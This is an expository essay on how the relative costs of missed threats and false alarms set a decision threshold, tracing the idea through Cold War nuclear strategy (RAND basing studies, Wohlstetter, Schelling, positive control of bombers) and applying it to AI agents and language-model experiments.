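# Lowering the cost of a missed threat so that an agent can afford to trust

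## How the cost of a missed threat sets the threshold

An agent often has to decide how to treat another agent before it knows whether that agent is hostile. Governments face this problem when a rival moves troops toward a border, and banks face it when a customer makes an unusual transfer. So do AI agents now, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks and deal with other programs on someone's behalf. The agent can trust a hostile agent, which is a missed threat, or treat a harmless one as hostile, which is a false alarm. No policy rules out both mistakes while the evidence is uncertain, so the agent needs a threshold, which is the probability of hostility above which it treats the other agent as hostile.

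A rational agent sets its threshold for responding according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a single missed threat would ruin the agent, it should respond on slight evidence, and it will then respond to many harmless agents. Those false alarms can also be disastrous, since a nuclear power that fires on a false warning starts the war it feared. Better evidence would help, but it is often slow to arrive or easy to fake. Strategists in the late 1950s therefore asked how a country could change its stakes so that it could safely wait for better evidence. The same question now arises for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that high stakes may create "extreme pressures for agents to defect against others", which would make trust harder to establish and could lead to conflict.

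### Deriving the rule

Suppose the other agent is hostile with probability p and otherwise harmless. The first agent can trust it or treat it as an enemy. This gives four possible outcomes, with payoffs in arbitrary units.

| | Other is harmless | Other is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | −100 |
| Respond | −50 | −20 |

Responding to a harmless agent costs 50, perhaps because it ruins a useful relationship. Responding to a hostile one still costs 20, because a fight harms even the side that expected it.

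The cost of a false alarm, a, is the extra loss compared with having trusted: 0 − (−50) = 50. The cost of a missed threat, m, is the extra loss compared with having responded: −20 − (−100) = 80. The agent would have lost 20 to a hostile opponent even if it had responded, so only 80 of the 100 counts toward m.

With probability p the other is hostile, and responding saves m. With probability 1 − p the other is harmless, and responding wastes a. So responding is the better choice when

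p × m > (1 − p) × a

Moving every term with p to the left gives p × (a + m) > a, and dividing by a + m gives the rule:

**respond when p > a / (a + m)**

In the example the threshold is 50 / 130, or about 0.385. Suppose the evidence suggests that the other party is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. The agent then loses 50 on average by trusting and 35 by responding, so it should respond.

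Now suppose the agent becomes more resilient, so that trusting a hostile agent loses it 40 instead of 100, and nothing else changes. The cost of a missed threat falls to −20 − (−40) = 20, and the threshold rises to 50 / 70, or about 0.714. At the same even odds, trusting now loses only 20 on average while responding still loses 35, so evidence that previously justified a hostile response now justifies trusting.

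The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed threat costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9 percent; at a hundred times, it is about 1 percent. Suppose an agent with the 1 percent threshold meets fifty others, each with a 2 percent chance of being hostile. It will respond to all fifty, although on average forty-nine of them will be harmless, and given its stakes, this reasoning is correct. If the cost of a missed threat, m, falls to zero, the threshold is 1 and the agent has nothing to gain from responding even when it is certain of an attack.

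In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) derived the same rule for nuclear war. He considered a Soviet government that must either wait or strike first. The "critical risk" is the probability of an American attack at which the two options are equally good. It equals the payoff of peace minus the payoff of striking first, divided by the payoff of peace minus the payoff of being struck first. Ellsberg assumed that a first strike has the same payoff whether or not the victim was about to attack, so the fraction is exactly a / (a + m). He pointed out that if the critical risk is low, a strike could be a rational response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system sometimes produces.

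Doctors use the rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who recommend treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating the sick and H is the harm of treating the healthy. This is the same formula with B in place of m and H in place of a. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula counts the same thing twice if the definition of the disease includes the bad outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent. Similarly, if an agent were called hostile only when real damage followed, resilience would lower both p and m, and the same protection would be counted twice. Hostility therefore has to mean that the other agent will attack or cheat, however little damage results.

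### Raising the threshold without making trust affordable

An agent can raise the threshold by lowering m or by raising a, but raising a leaves it much worse off than lowering m would. Suppose a false alarm cost 200 instead of 50 because the agent had promised to pay heavy compensation for any unjustified response. The threshold would be 200 / 280, or 0.714, the same as the resilient agent's. The agent would wait for equally strong evidence before responding, but each missed threat would do as much harm as before, and it would miss threats more often.

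A subtler version of the same trap arises because m measures the loss against what responding would have achieved, so m also falls when responding stops working. If responding to a hostile agent meant a loss of 80 instead of 20, m would be 20 and the threshold would again be 0.714, but the agent would be patient because it had lost its defence.

| Change to the example | a | m | Threshold | Better action at p = 0.5 | Average loss |
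|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 | 0.385 | Respond | 35 |
| Resilience: a missed threat costs 40 in all | 50 | 20 | 0.714 | Trust | 20 |
| False alarms cost 200 | 200 | 80 | 0.714 | Trust | 50 |
| Response to a hostile agent costs 80 | 50 | 20 | 0.714 | Trust | 50 |

Only the resilient agent loses less than it did at the start. A designer can't tell the last three rows apart by the threshold alone, so the measure to watch is the payoff from trusting a hostile agent.

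### Three ways to change the stakes

Resilience is the ability to take harm and recover. Spare capacity, reserves and good backups all provide it. It directly reduces the loss from a missed threat, which is −100 in the table.

A survivable retaliatory force, also called a second-strike capability, can strike back after a surprise attack. It does not stop the first blow, but it lets a country wait without losing its ability to retaliate, so the country has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Unlike resilience, the threat of retaliation can also lower p itself, because an opponent who expects to suffer in return has less reason to attack.

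A reversible first response is a protective step that an agent takes on weak evidence and can withdraw with little loss if the alarm was false. Bombers, for example, could take off on a warning and be recalled. Because little is lost in a false alarm, the step has a low threshold of its own, and its protection lets the agent delay drastic action until it knows more. The threshold calculation must then include this step as a third action.

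### Jervis and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known statement of the general argument comes from political science. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why states that only want to be left in peace still arm against each other and sometimes fight. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Jervis analysed it with two standard games, one of which is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

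In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. A player who cooperates with a defector gets the "sucker's" payoff, S. From best to worst, the order is T > R > P > S. If these payoffs are penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 respectively, a player does better to defect whether the other player cooperates (0 instead of 2) or defects (6 instead of 10). So two players who care only about their own penalties both defect and get 6 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

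The threshold formula fits this game awkwardly. If trusting means cooperating and responding means defecting, the cost of a missed threat is P − S, which is 4 here, and the cost of a false alarm is R − T, which is −2. Because defecting against a cooperator increases the agent's payoff, defecting is the better choice in a single round however unlikely hostility is, and lowering m does not change that. Jervis's argument requires a game in which mutual cooperation is each side's first choice. The article's other game, the Stag Hunt, meets this condition because hunters who work together catch a stag, which they all prefer to the rabbit each could catch by deserting the hunt. A Prisoner's Dilemma that the players expect to repeat indefinitely can resemble a Stag Hunt, because a player who defects today may lose the benefits of cooperation later.

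Jervis listed what makes cooperation likelier in games of that kind, and each item corresponds to a change in the formula. Larger gains from mutual cooperation (a higher R) and smaller gains from exploiting the other (a lower T) raise a. A smaller loss from being exploited (a higher S) lowers m. A more harmful breakdown (a lower P) also lowers m, but by making the response worse, as in the table's last row. A stronger expectation that the other will cooperate means a lower p.

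Jervis argued that fear of the loss from being exploited "most strongly drives the security dilemma". A hunter who will starve without food today may grab the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can risk cooperating. Jervis also argued that when the loss is tolerable, players who had to move at the same moment can move in turn, because each can bear the risk of waiting to see what the other does first. A state that could survive any surprise attack does not have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger.

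Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars illustrate the argument. Britain, an island with stable politics, could let minor wars on the Continent run their course and still stop an aggressor once its aims were plain. Austria had powerful neighbours on every side and feared that foreign revolutions would spread to its territory. If Austria had waited until an aggressor's aims were plain, it would have been in grave danger. Its foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of weaker states, a doctrine British leaders rejected. A proposal from the 1970s would have guaranteed white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. Jervis expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, since nobody would need to rush to leave for fear of being the last one out. Jervis picked these cases to illustrate the argument, so they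 cannot show how often it holds.

### Whether people and language models follow the rule

Controlled experiments give the argument only limited support. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 participants that varied the payoffs of games strangers played once. Two of the experiments changed the loss from being exploited while holding fixed the temptation to defect and the gains from cooperation. A smaller loss did not reliably raise cooperation in any of the three experiments, while larger gains from mutual cooperation raised it in all of them. An earlier analysis by Mengel of 73 games from many studies had found that the risk of exploitation best explained how often people cooperated. That effect disappeared when Gächter and colleagues kept only the games that met the full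 definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

This is weaker evidence against Jervis than it looks. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns more than cooperation at every p, so the rule predicts no change for players who care only about money. Nobody in these games risked a loss close to ruin, either. Jervis cited laboratory support from repeated games, where the incentives are different. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that people will become more trusting merely because someone has reduced what they could lose.

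Language models can fail at the more basic step of keeping to a probability estimate and acting on it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, then gave them the costs of both errors and asked for a decision. In one case, unnecessary support cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so offering support was the better choice if the probability of dropout was above about 9 percent. The models often acted against the probability they had just stated. They also changed their probabilities after seeing the payoffs, even with the same evidence. This second fault matters a great deal here because the approach assumes that an agent's estimate of hostility stays the same when its stakes change. Training the models to keep their original estimate and choose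 the action that followed from it made them substantially more coherent, including on subjects absent from the training data.

Larger models do better when told the stakes. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studied medical triage, where the missed threat is an emergency that the model fails to send to hospital. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had caught only 48 percent of emergencies. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind that service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half with no increase in unnecessary referrals. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. Two Claude models moved in the right direction, but by less than the instruction called for. With no ratio in the prompt, each model's decisions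 still implied one, which varied widely between models. Patients are not adversaries, so the result may not fully apply to agents that face adversaries. But it suggests that an operator who gives an AI agent good backups should also tell the agent about them, or it may go on acting as if a missed threat were ruinous.

The size of the payoffs can affect how agents behave even when the threshold stays the same. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor scales a and m equally, so the threshold doesn't change. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties given above by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 in 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. They tested five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, each playing against a copy of itself. Cooperation changed substantially with the factor, often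 in opposite directions for different models. An engineer who lowers m for such agents would therefore have to test how they behave, because the formula alone isn't enough to predict it.

### The other agent reacts

The arithmetic so far treats p as a fixed fact about the other agent. In practice, the other agent can see that the stakes have changed, and it has its own threshold.

A state's safety sometimes reassures its neighbours. Jervis observed that a state that is hard to conquer can keep an army too small to frighten anyone. But a state may be safe because it is stronger than everyone else, which lets it exploit its neighbours, who will arm in reply. Others may also take advantage of a state's patience. Between the wars, British leaders were so anxious to avoid a needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

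In an example from Ellsberg, the United States puts slow, unprotected missiles in Europe, a seemingly sensible measure that backfires. The missiles add to the damage America could do by striking first, but they add very little to what it could do in retaliation, because Soviet forces could destroy most of them in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union now has more to lose by waiting and almost as much to gain by attacking, so its threshold for attacking falls. It may also think an American attack is more likely than before. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such fears could reinforce each other even between two rational players, with each side's alarm at the other's fears multiplying a small initial probability of attack.

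The same reasoning led some American analysts around 1960 to conclude that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. If those missiles could survive a first strike, the Soviet government would have less reason to launch them on a false warning. Jervis, who reports the argument, also notes that an opponent who no longer fears attack is harder to coerce and may use its new safety as cover for other kinds of aggression.

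## Protecting the American bomber force against surprise attack

American strategists came to the idea of a survivable retaliatory force by asking the narrower question of where the Air Force should keep its bombers. In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND, a research organisation under contract to the Air Force, how the striking force would fare under atomic attack. Most of the bombers could not reach the Soviet Union and return without using bases overseas. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266, 1954), Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues at RAND concentrated on those bases, which were then the weakest point of the force because an attacker could reach them with heavier loads and little warning. In the early 1950s the Air Force brought many of the bombers home and kept the foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

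The bombers were also vulnerable at their bases in the United States. RAND's sequel, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (R-290, 1956), worked through many possible attacks on Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the long-range bombers. In one, 148 Soviet bombers approached at low altitude along routes with little radar cover, and the first wave destroyed 95 percent of the American aircraft. In another, 56 bombers, most of them flying alone, destroyed or damaged 86 percent of SAC's bombers. SAC had only 29 bomber bases in the United States, and a single Soviet aircraft over a base could destroy 65 aircraft on the ground. RAND concluded that a large but unprotected force would invite attack, because an enemy who could win only by striking first would have to try.

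RAND proposed some fifty measures that depended on one another. Shelters and a wider spread of bases would force an attacker to send a raid big enough for radar to recognise. New radar to the south would detect it sooner, and quicker procedures would get the bombers away in the time gained. Spare airfields and sturdier communications would then let scattered aircraft regroup and strike back. The programme would cost $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defences. RAND compared it with spending the same money on 90 more bombers and 60 more tankers. It estimated that after a joint attack by missiles and bombers, the protected force could destroy 85 percent of its targets in Soviet cities, while the larger force could destroy at most 8 percent if none of it had been on alert. Putting a third of the larger force on alert would help, but not enough to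 deter an attack.

Shelters made the biggest difference against missiles. RAND expected early Soviet missiles to miss by about five nautical miles on average. That inaccuracy would hardly protect parked bombers, because a one-megaton bomb could wreck them from more than four miles away. A strong concrete shelter would survive all but the closest hits. RAND estimated that an attacker could destroy 80 percent of the unprotected force with 250 missiles but would need 16,800 if the force had shelters. Shelters would offer less of an advantage as missiles became more accurate.

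These calculations rested on guesses about Soviet forces that RAND considered cautious. RAND modeled attacks by 250 and 500 intercontinental missiles around 1961, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. The danger was less immediate than RAND thought, although unprotected aircraft would have been just as vulnerable whenever the Soviet Union acquired the missiles.

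R-290 also contains an early version of the reversible first response. SAC started preparing its bombers for escape only after the air defence command had declared an alert. Such alerts disrupted civilian life so badly that commanders would need clear evidence before declaring one. RAND wanted SAC to take less disruptive steps of its own, such as assembling crews, on much weaker evidence. Each step would have its own threshold of evidence, so the more disruptive steps would rarely follow a false alarm, and no ambiguous warning would be enough to start a war. RAND also saw a benefit in the false alarms, which would give the crews realistic practice.

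### Striking first and striking second

Two years later, *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) took the argument to the public. It distinguished a country's strike-first capability, which is what it can do with its whole force at a moment of its own choosing, from its strike-second capability, which is what it can do with whatever is left after a surprise attack. An enemy planning a surprise attack needs to fear only the strike-second capability, so Wohlstetter rejected most commentators' belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other.

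The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought that aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive anything short of being inside the bomb's crater. Each bomber would still have only about one chance in a million of surviving, because the attacker could aim a thousand missiles at each shelter. If each missile had just a 1.4 percent chance of a direct hit, the chance that all thousand would miss would be about that low.

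Even a bomber that survived might never deliver its bomb. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear.

| Hurdle | An example of the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, despite accidents and false alarms | Keeping a third of the bombers in the air would be extremely expensive |
| Survive the attack | Bombers on the ground might get no useful warning of missiles fired from the sea |
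| Decide to retaliate and pass on the order | The attacker can jam radio links and destroy communication centres |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Most bombers depended on tankers or overseas bases |
| Get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | Small missiles can carry few decoys |
| Destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation | A city that five warheads could half destroy might need sixty if its people had shelters |

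A force that fails at any one of these can't retaliate, and a design can do well at one but badly at another. The Polaris missile, which the Navy planned to launch from hidden submarines, looked very likely to survive an attack. But orders might not reach the submarines, and the missile was too small and inaccurate to reliably destroy a well-sheltered target.

Wohlstetter also showed why the United States couldn't protect its bomber force just by buying more bombers. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years. If the squadron was unprotected, a Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it. Some missiles would fail or miss, so the attacker would need several for each squadron, but Wohlstetter still put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour. A defender who answered each new missile with another unprotected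 squadron would soon run out of money. Shelters could reverse the ratio by multiplying the number of missiles the attacker needed for each target.

Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, reports that historians disagree over whether the idea of stability came first from Wohlstetter, the strategist Bernard Brodie or the economist Thomas Schelling. By Gavin's account, Wohlstetter stressed the link between stability and survivable forces, while Brodie and Schelling at first did not. R-290 supports an early date at RAND, since in 1956 it called the possibility of protecting the force the most important element of stability. Schelling later acknowledged the deep influence of Wohlstetter's paper.

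### Two gunmen who cannot wait

Wohlstetter compared two countries with powerful but vulnerable forces to gunmen in a Western. If whoever shoots first will win, each takes an extraordinary risk by waiting. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, added that both gunmen could honestly plead self-defence, since each thought the other was about to shoot.

Two gains can tempt a country to strike first. The preemptive incentive is the gain from attacking an opponent who is about to attack, compared with being caught by surprise. The predatory incentive is the gain from attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. The gunmen may have no predatory incentive, since both would prefer to go home, but their preemptive incentive is so large that a slight suspicion is enough to make them shoot. When the only available response is to strike, the preemptive incentive is the cost of a missed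 threat, m, in the threshold formula.

If both gunmen knew they would live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain much by drawing first. A survivable retaliatory force gives a country the same assurance. Wohlstetter did not expect such a force to deter every attack, because deterrence depends on what else the enemy fears. Soviet leaders might attack if they faced defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading among their allies, or what looked like an imminent American strike. The Soviet Union had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War, so Wohlstetter thought its leaders might accept terrible losses if waiting looked worse.

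### Accidents, warning and time to think

By 1960, newspapers and novels often described how a war might begin by accident, with a meteor on a radar screen or a rogue general. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, objected that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident matters when it leads someone to decide that war has begun or is about to begin. Besides preventing accidents, then, a country can arrange its forces so that a frightened government on either side has less reason to choose war.

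Deterrence has to be stronger to prevent this than to prevent a planned attack. In calm times, an enemy compares starting a war with having peace. After an accident, it may compare starting a war with suffering a worse one that it expects the other side to start. An attack then looks like insurance, and the threat to retaliate has to make even that insurance unattractive. Threatening to strike first makes an attack more attractive, because a government that fears a devastating first strike has more reason to strike quickly itself.

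If a government gains nothing by striking an hour earlier and loses nothing by striking an hour later, it can use the hour to find out what happened. Schelling saw two ways to make sure that a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. The first is good warning, which gives bombers and missiles time to leave before the attack lands. The second is to make them able to survive the attack in hardened underground sites, in submarines or in the air.

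If the only aim is to be able to retaliate, warning and survivability are partly substitutes, and they compete for the same money. But they affect a leader who has just received an alarm very differently. A force that needs fifteen minutes to escape is safe only if someone acts on the warning in time. The leader can act at once and perhaps start a war over a false alarm, or wait and perhaps lose the force. Better electronics cannot remove that choice, and Schelling remarked that the person in charge might be "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as fast as a computer. A force that can survive without warning lets the leader wait for better evidence.

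Whether this is enough depends on what an early strike could achieve. If the alarm reports that enemy missiles are already in flight, launching at once would save only the retaliatory force, not any cities, so a country that has already protected its force loses almost nothing by waiting. If the alarm reports that the enemy is preparing to attack but has not launched, an early strike might destroy the enemy's weapons on the ground and spare millions of people. Protecting one's own weapons does little to remove the temptation to strike first in that case, which goes away only when the enemy's weapons are safe as well.

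Schelling argued that protecting one country's force lets its opponent wait too. Soviet leaders could assume that the most likely motive for an American attack was fear of a Soviet one. If the Americans were confident that they could retaliate, they would be less afraid and less likely to attack in panic, so the Soviet leaders could be less afraid of them. Schelling called this "double security". It reverses the spiral of mutual fear he had described in 1958. The opponent has to know about the protection, so a country that kept its shelters and submarines secret would lose this part of the benefit.

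Invented numbers can illustrate how much of the improvement can come through the opponent. Suppose a country loses nothing if there is peace. A country that strikes first loses 10 if it disarms its opponent and 80 if the opponent can retaliate. A country that is struck first loses 100 if the attack disarms it and 90 if its force survives. As in Ellsberg's calculation, each country's threshold for attacking is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

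| Whose force can survive | Country A's threshold | Country B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| A's only | 11% | 80% |
| Both | 89% | 89% |

When A protects its force, A's threshold barely changes, because A could still gain a great deal by disarming B. But B's threshold rises from 10 to 80 percent. B is now much less likely to attack, so A should assign a lower probability to an attack. When both forces can survive, neither side should strike unless it is nearly certain that an attack is coming.

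The loss from an actual surprise attack has only fallen from 100 to 90, though. If deterrence fails anyway, the country that waited still suffers a catastrophe.

### The risk of accidents

Wohlstetter admitted that the measures that make a force harder to destroy, such as greater alertness, dispersal and mobility, also raise the risk of an unintended war, though by less than they reduce the risk of a deliberate one. The risk rises because more crews handle armed weapons in more places, sometimes under looser central control. Bombers had already had accidents in 1958 at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and at Florence, South Carolina. Wohlstetter wanted planners to favour measures that reduced accidents without making a surprise attack easier, such as the procedure that sent bombers home unless they received a further order.

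Schelling answered that a force can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air may cause more crashes than keeping them on the ground, but with some bombers safely in the air, the government is under less pressure to act on an ambiguous alarm. More accidents may then lead to fewer decisions for war. This is a good reason not to judge a force by its accident record alone, but it doesn't show which effect is larger. Neither Schelling nor Wohlstetter measured the two risks, and a crew that launched without orders would bypass the careful decision Schelling was relying on. Schelling also noted that spending on better communications and tighter control over each weapon can reduce accidents directly.

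Protection that depends on high alert also wears off. A country can put extra bombers in the air and keep crews on duty around the clock for a few days, but then the crews tire and the aircraft have to land, so an enemy may only need to wait. Schelling worried about what would happen if both sides went on high alert after an incident. Each could deter an attack while it stayed on alert, but each would also be well placed to attack if the other relaxed first. The governments would need a way to stand down together, with observers to confirm that both were doing it. Schelling wanted them to work out a plan for this in advance, since a crisis might leave only hours for negotiation. Submarines and underground shelters avoid much of this problem because they can protect weapons for years.

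### When a higher limit on missiles is safer

Schelling used a simple example to show that having fewer weapons could make nuclear war harder to prevent, although people who wanted to prevent it usually wanted fewer. In it, two countries agree to hold the same number of missiles. Each believes it needs 100 left after a surprise attack to inflict enough damage in return. Each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at.

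With 200 missiles on each side, an attacker who fires one at each target destroys half of them on average and leaves 100. Slightly more than 200 missiles would therefore leave the victim with fewer than the 100 it needs. With 400 on each side, one shot at each target leaves 200 and a second leaves 100, so the attacker needs more than 800. With 800 on each side, the attacker needs three shots at each target, or more than 2,400 missiles. Each doubling of the victim's force requires one more shot at every target.

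| Missiles allowed to each side | Shots at each target | Missiles the attacker needs | Extra missiles the attacker must build or hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | about 200 | almost none |
| 400 | 2 | about 800 | about 400 |
| 800 | 3 | about 2,400 | about 1,600 |

A country could come close to disarming its rival with the missiles the treaty allowed at the lowest limit, but it would need three times its permitted force to do so at the highest. Cheating would also be harder at the highest limit, because a country would have to hide 1,600 missiles to gain what a handful of hidden ones would give it at the lowest. The higher limit would also make a country less anxious about falling slightly behind.

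The result depends partly on an assumption that Schelling stated in a footnote, that the attacker can't see which targets it has already destroyed. If it could, it would fire again only at the survivors. On average it would need two missiles for each one it destroyed, or 600 against a force of 400 and 1,400 against a force of 800. A higher limit would still help, but the attacker would never need more than twice the permitted number. Missiles with several warheads would weaken the argument more. If each missile carried three warheads that could hit different targets, 800 missiles would carry the 2,400 warheads needed to disarm a rival with 800. The United States and the Soviet Union both deployed such missiles in the 1970s.

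The example shows that a reduction in arms can remove the surplus that made a surprise attack hopeless, so each proposal's effect on the advantage of striking first has to be worked out separately. Schelling did not offer it as a strong argument for an arms race. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) argued that rivals might sensibly negotiate for more, fewer or different arms. An advantage in striking first makes war more likely, so it hurts both sides even when they share it equally. A country may therefore do well to give up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack if its rival does the same.

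By this reasoning, a missile submarine that nobody can find is good news even when it belongs to the enemy, because its owner has no need to fire early. Schelling still thought the American navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet navy found one first, but he hoped the search would fail. Such judgements can quickly go out of date. Schelling warned that a satellite welcomed one year for the warning it gave might prove useful for finding targets the next.

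### Safe arsenals and smaller wars

A country that no longer fears a surprise attack may become bolder in other ways. In the 1950s the United States relied on the threat of an all-out nuclear attack to protect its allies as well as itself. If the Soviet force could survive such an attack, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, and Soviet leaders might think they could seize something small without risking a nuclear war. Schelling raised this objection in *The Strategy of Conflict* and conceded much of it. He granted that countries might be less inhibited about limited wars of every kind once neither side had to fear that a small clash would set off an all-out surprise attack. Political scientists later called this the stability-instability paradox.

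Schelling replied that the defender gains the same freedom as the aggressor. While forces are vulnerable, even a small act of retaliation is dangerous, because the enemy may mistake it for the start of an all-out attack and launch everything. When both forces can survive an attack, that mistake is much less likely, so a threat of limited retaliation is easier to believe. Schelling did not claim that limited retaliation was safe or that it would deter small attacks as well as the old threat had. His argument therefore only partly answers the objection. Small attacks and limited retaliation both become easier to risk, which could mean more fighting, even if each fight is less likely to end in total war.

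Wohlstetter argued that small wars might not stay separate from large ones, because a country losing badly in a limited war may come to think that waiting is more dangerous than striking. Safer arsenals raise the threshold for striking first, but the conflicts they permit may also raise the probability of attack. Safer arsenals are still an improvement if the threshold rises more than the probability does, but there is no general way to know that it will.

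Gavin finds the same difficulty in Schelling's own advice. While Schelling was writing about how to make nuclear forces stable, he was also writing about how to use the risk of nuclear war to pressure an opponent. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling argued that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk to the enemy, not to win the battle. Schelling thought that by setting off a few weapons, the United States would show resolve and give the Soviet Union a chance to back down. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official under Kennedy, later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would reply with twelve, until somebody decided it would be better to use the advantages of a full first strike. Gavin also traces the gradual bombing of North Vietnam, meant more to send signals than to defeat an army,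 to Schelling's ideas about coercion.

The two halves of Schelling's thinking are less contradictory than they appear if neither side can gain by striking first, because a government can then raise the risk of war a little without giving its opponent a reason to launch everything. Nitze's objection depends on a first strike still having advantages. It did in 1961, when the Soviet Union had so few long-range missiles that its leaders had good reason to fear losing them in an American attack. Schelling's memo recommended deliberately frightening a government that probably still needed little provocation to strike.

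## Bombers that could be recalled and missiles that could not

Without shelters, American bombers could survive a surprise attack only by taking off before it arrived, so SAC needed a rule for responding to doubtful warnings. The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* set out a procedure called "fail safe". SAC would launch its alert bombers on a serious but ambiguous warning. Each crew would fly to a set point on the route to its target and turn back there unless it had received a coded order to continue.

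On 1 March 1958 the Air Force chief of staff told SAC's commander to launch the alert force this way in any defence emergency. President Eisenhower approved the system the same year, as Burr reports in *Launch on Warning* (2001), and it became known as positive control. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the checks to the public. SAC expected to learn whether an attack was real long before the bombers reached their turning points, and to recall them early if it was not. A crew ordered to continue had to check the order with its base and then wait for another message confirming it. Only the president could give the final order, unless he was unable to act.

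Wohlstetter compared this with launching the bombers under instructions to continue unless recalled. The two rules differ only when a radio fails. A crew under positive control then goes home, while a crew waiting for a recall flies on to bomb the Soviet Union. Suppose 300 bombers take off on a false alarm and each has a 0.1 percent chance of missing the recall. The chance that all of them hear it is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74 percent, leaving a 26 percent chance that at least one flies on. Over ten such alarms, that chance rises to 95 percent. The calculation assumes that the radios fail independently. If one broken transmitter could keep a whole wing from hearing the recall, failures might be rarer, but each would send many bombers on together.

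In a real war, positive control would keep some bombers from attacking because they never received the "go" word. In the Air Force's tests, 95 percent of the aircraft received it, so about 15 bombers out of 300 would have turned back. If SAC had instead relied on equally reliable recall messages, about 15 would have flown on after a false alarm. Losing a twentieth of the force in a war is plainly less bad than having 15 bombers attack by mistake. But an enemy who could jam the radios or destroy the command posts might send the whole force home, so positive control made SAC's communications a more tempting target.

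The Air Force also promised too much when it told the Joint Chiefs that it could launch the bombers "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. Wohlstetter claimed only that the procedure gave a government more time before it had to commit itself, and so made a miscalculation somewhat less likely.

### A third action in the threshold calculation

In the example at the start of this reference, an agent could either trust or respond. A reversible step, such as launching the bombers under positive control, gives it a third choice, a partial response. Suppose an agent that takes this step loses 2 if the other agent is harmless and 30 if the other is hostile. Against a hostile agent, 30 is much less than it would lose by trusting but more than it would lose by responding in full.

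| | Other is harmless | Other is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | −100 |
| Partial response | −2 | −30 |
| Full response | −50 | −20 |

If the other is hostile with probability p, the average loss is 100p from trusting, 2 + 28p from the partial response and 50 − 30p from the full response. The partial response is better than trusting when

2 + 28p < 100p, or p > 2/72 ≈ 0.028

and the full response is better than the partial one when

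50 − 30p < 2 + 28p, or p > 48/58 ≈ 0.83

With only two choices, the agent should have responded in full whenever it put the chance of hostility above 38.5 percent. With precautions as a third choice, it should take them once its estimate reaches 3 percent and respond in full only above 83 percent. At even odds, it loses an average of 16 by taking precautions, compared with 35 by responding in full and 50 by trusting.

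Both results come from using the original formula, a / (a + m), to compare each action with the next milder one. Moving from trust to the partial response adds 2 to the loss from a false alarm and reduces the loss by 70 if the other is hostile. Moving from the partial to the full response adds another 48 to the loss from a false alarm and reduces the loss from hostility by only 10 more. The full response is now hard to justify because the partial response already provides most of the protection.

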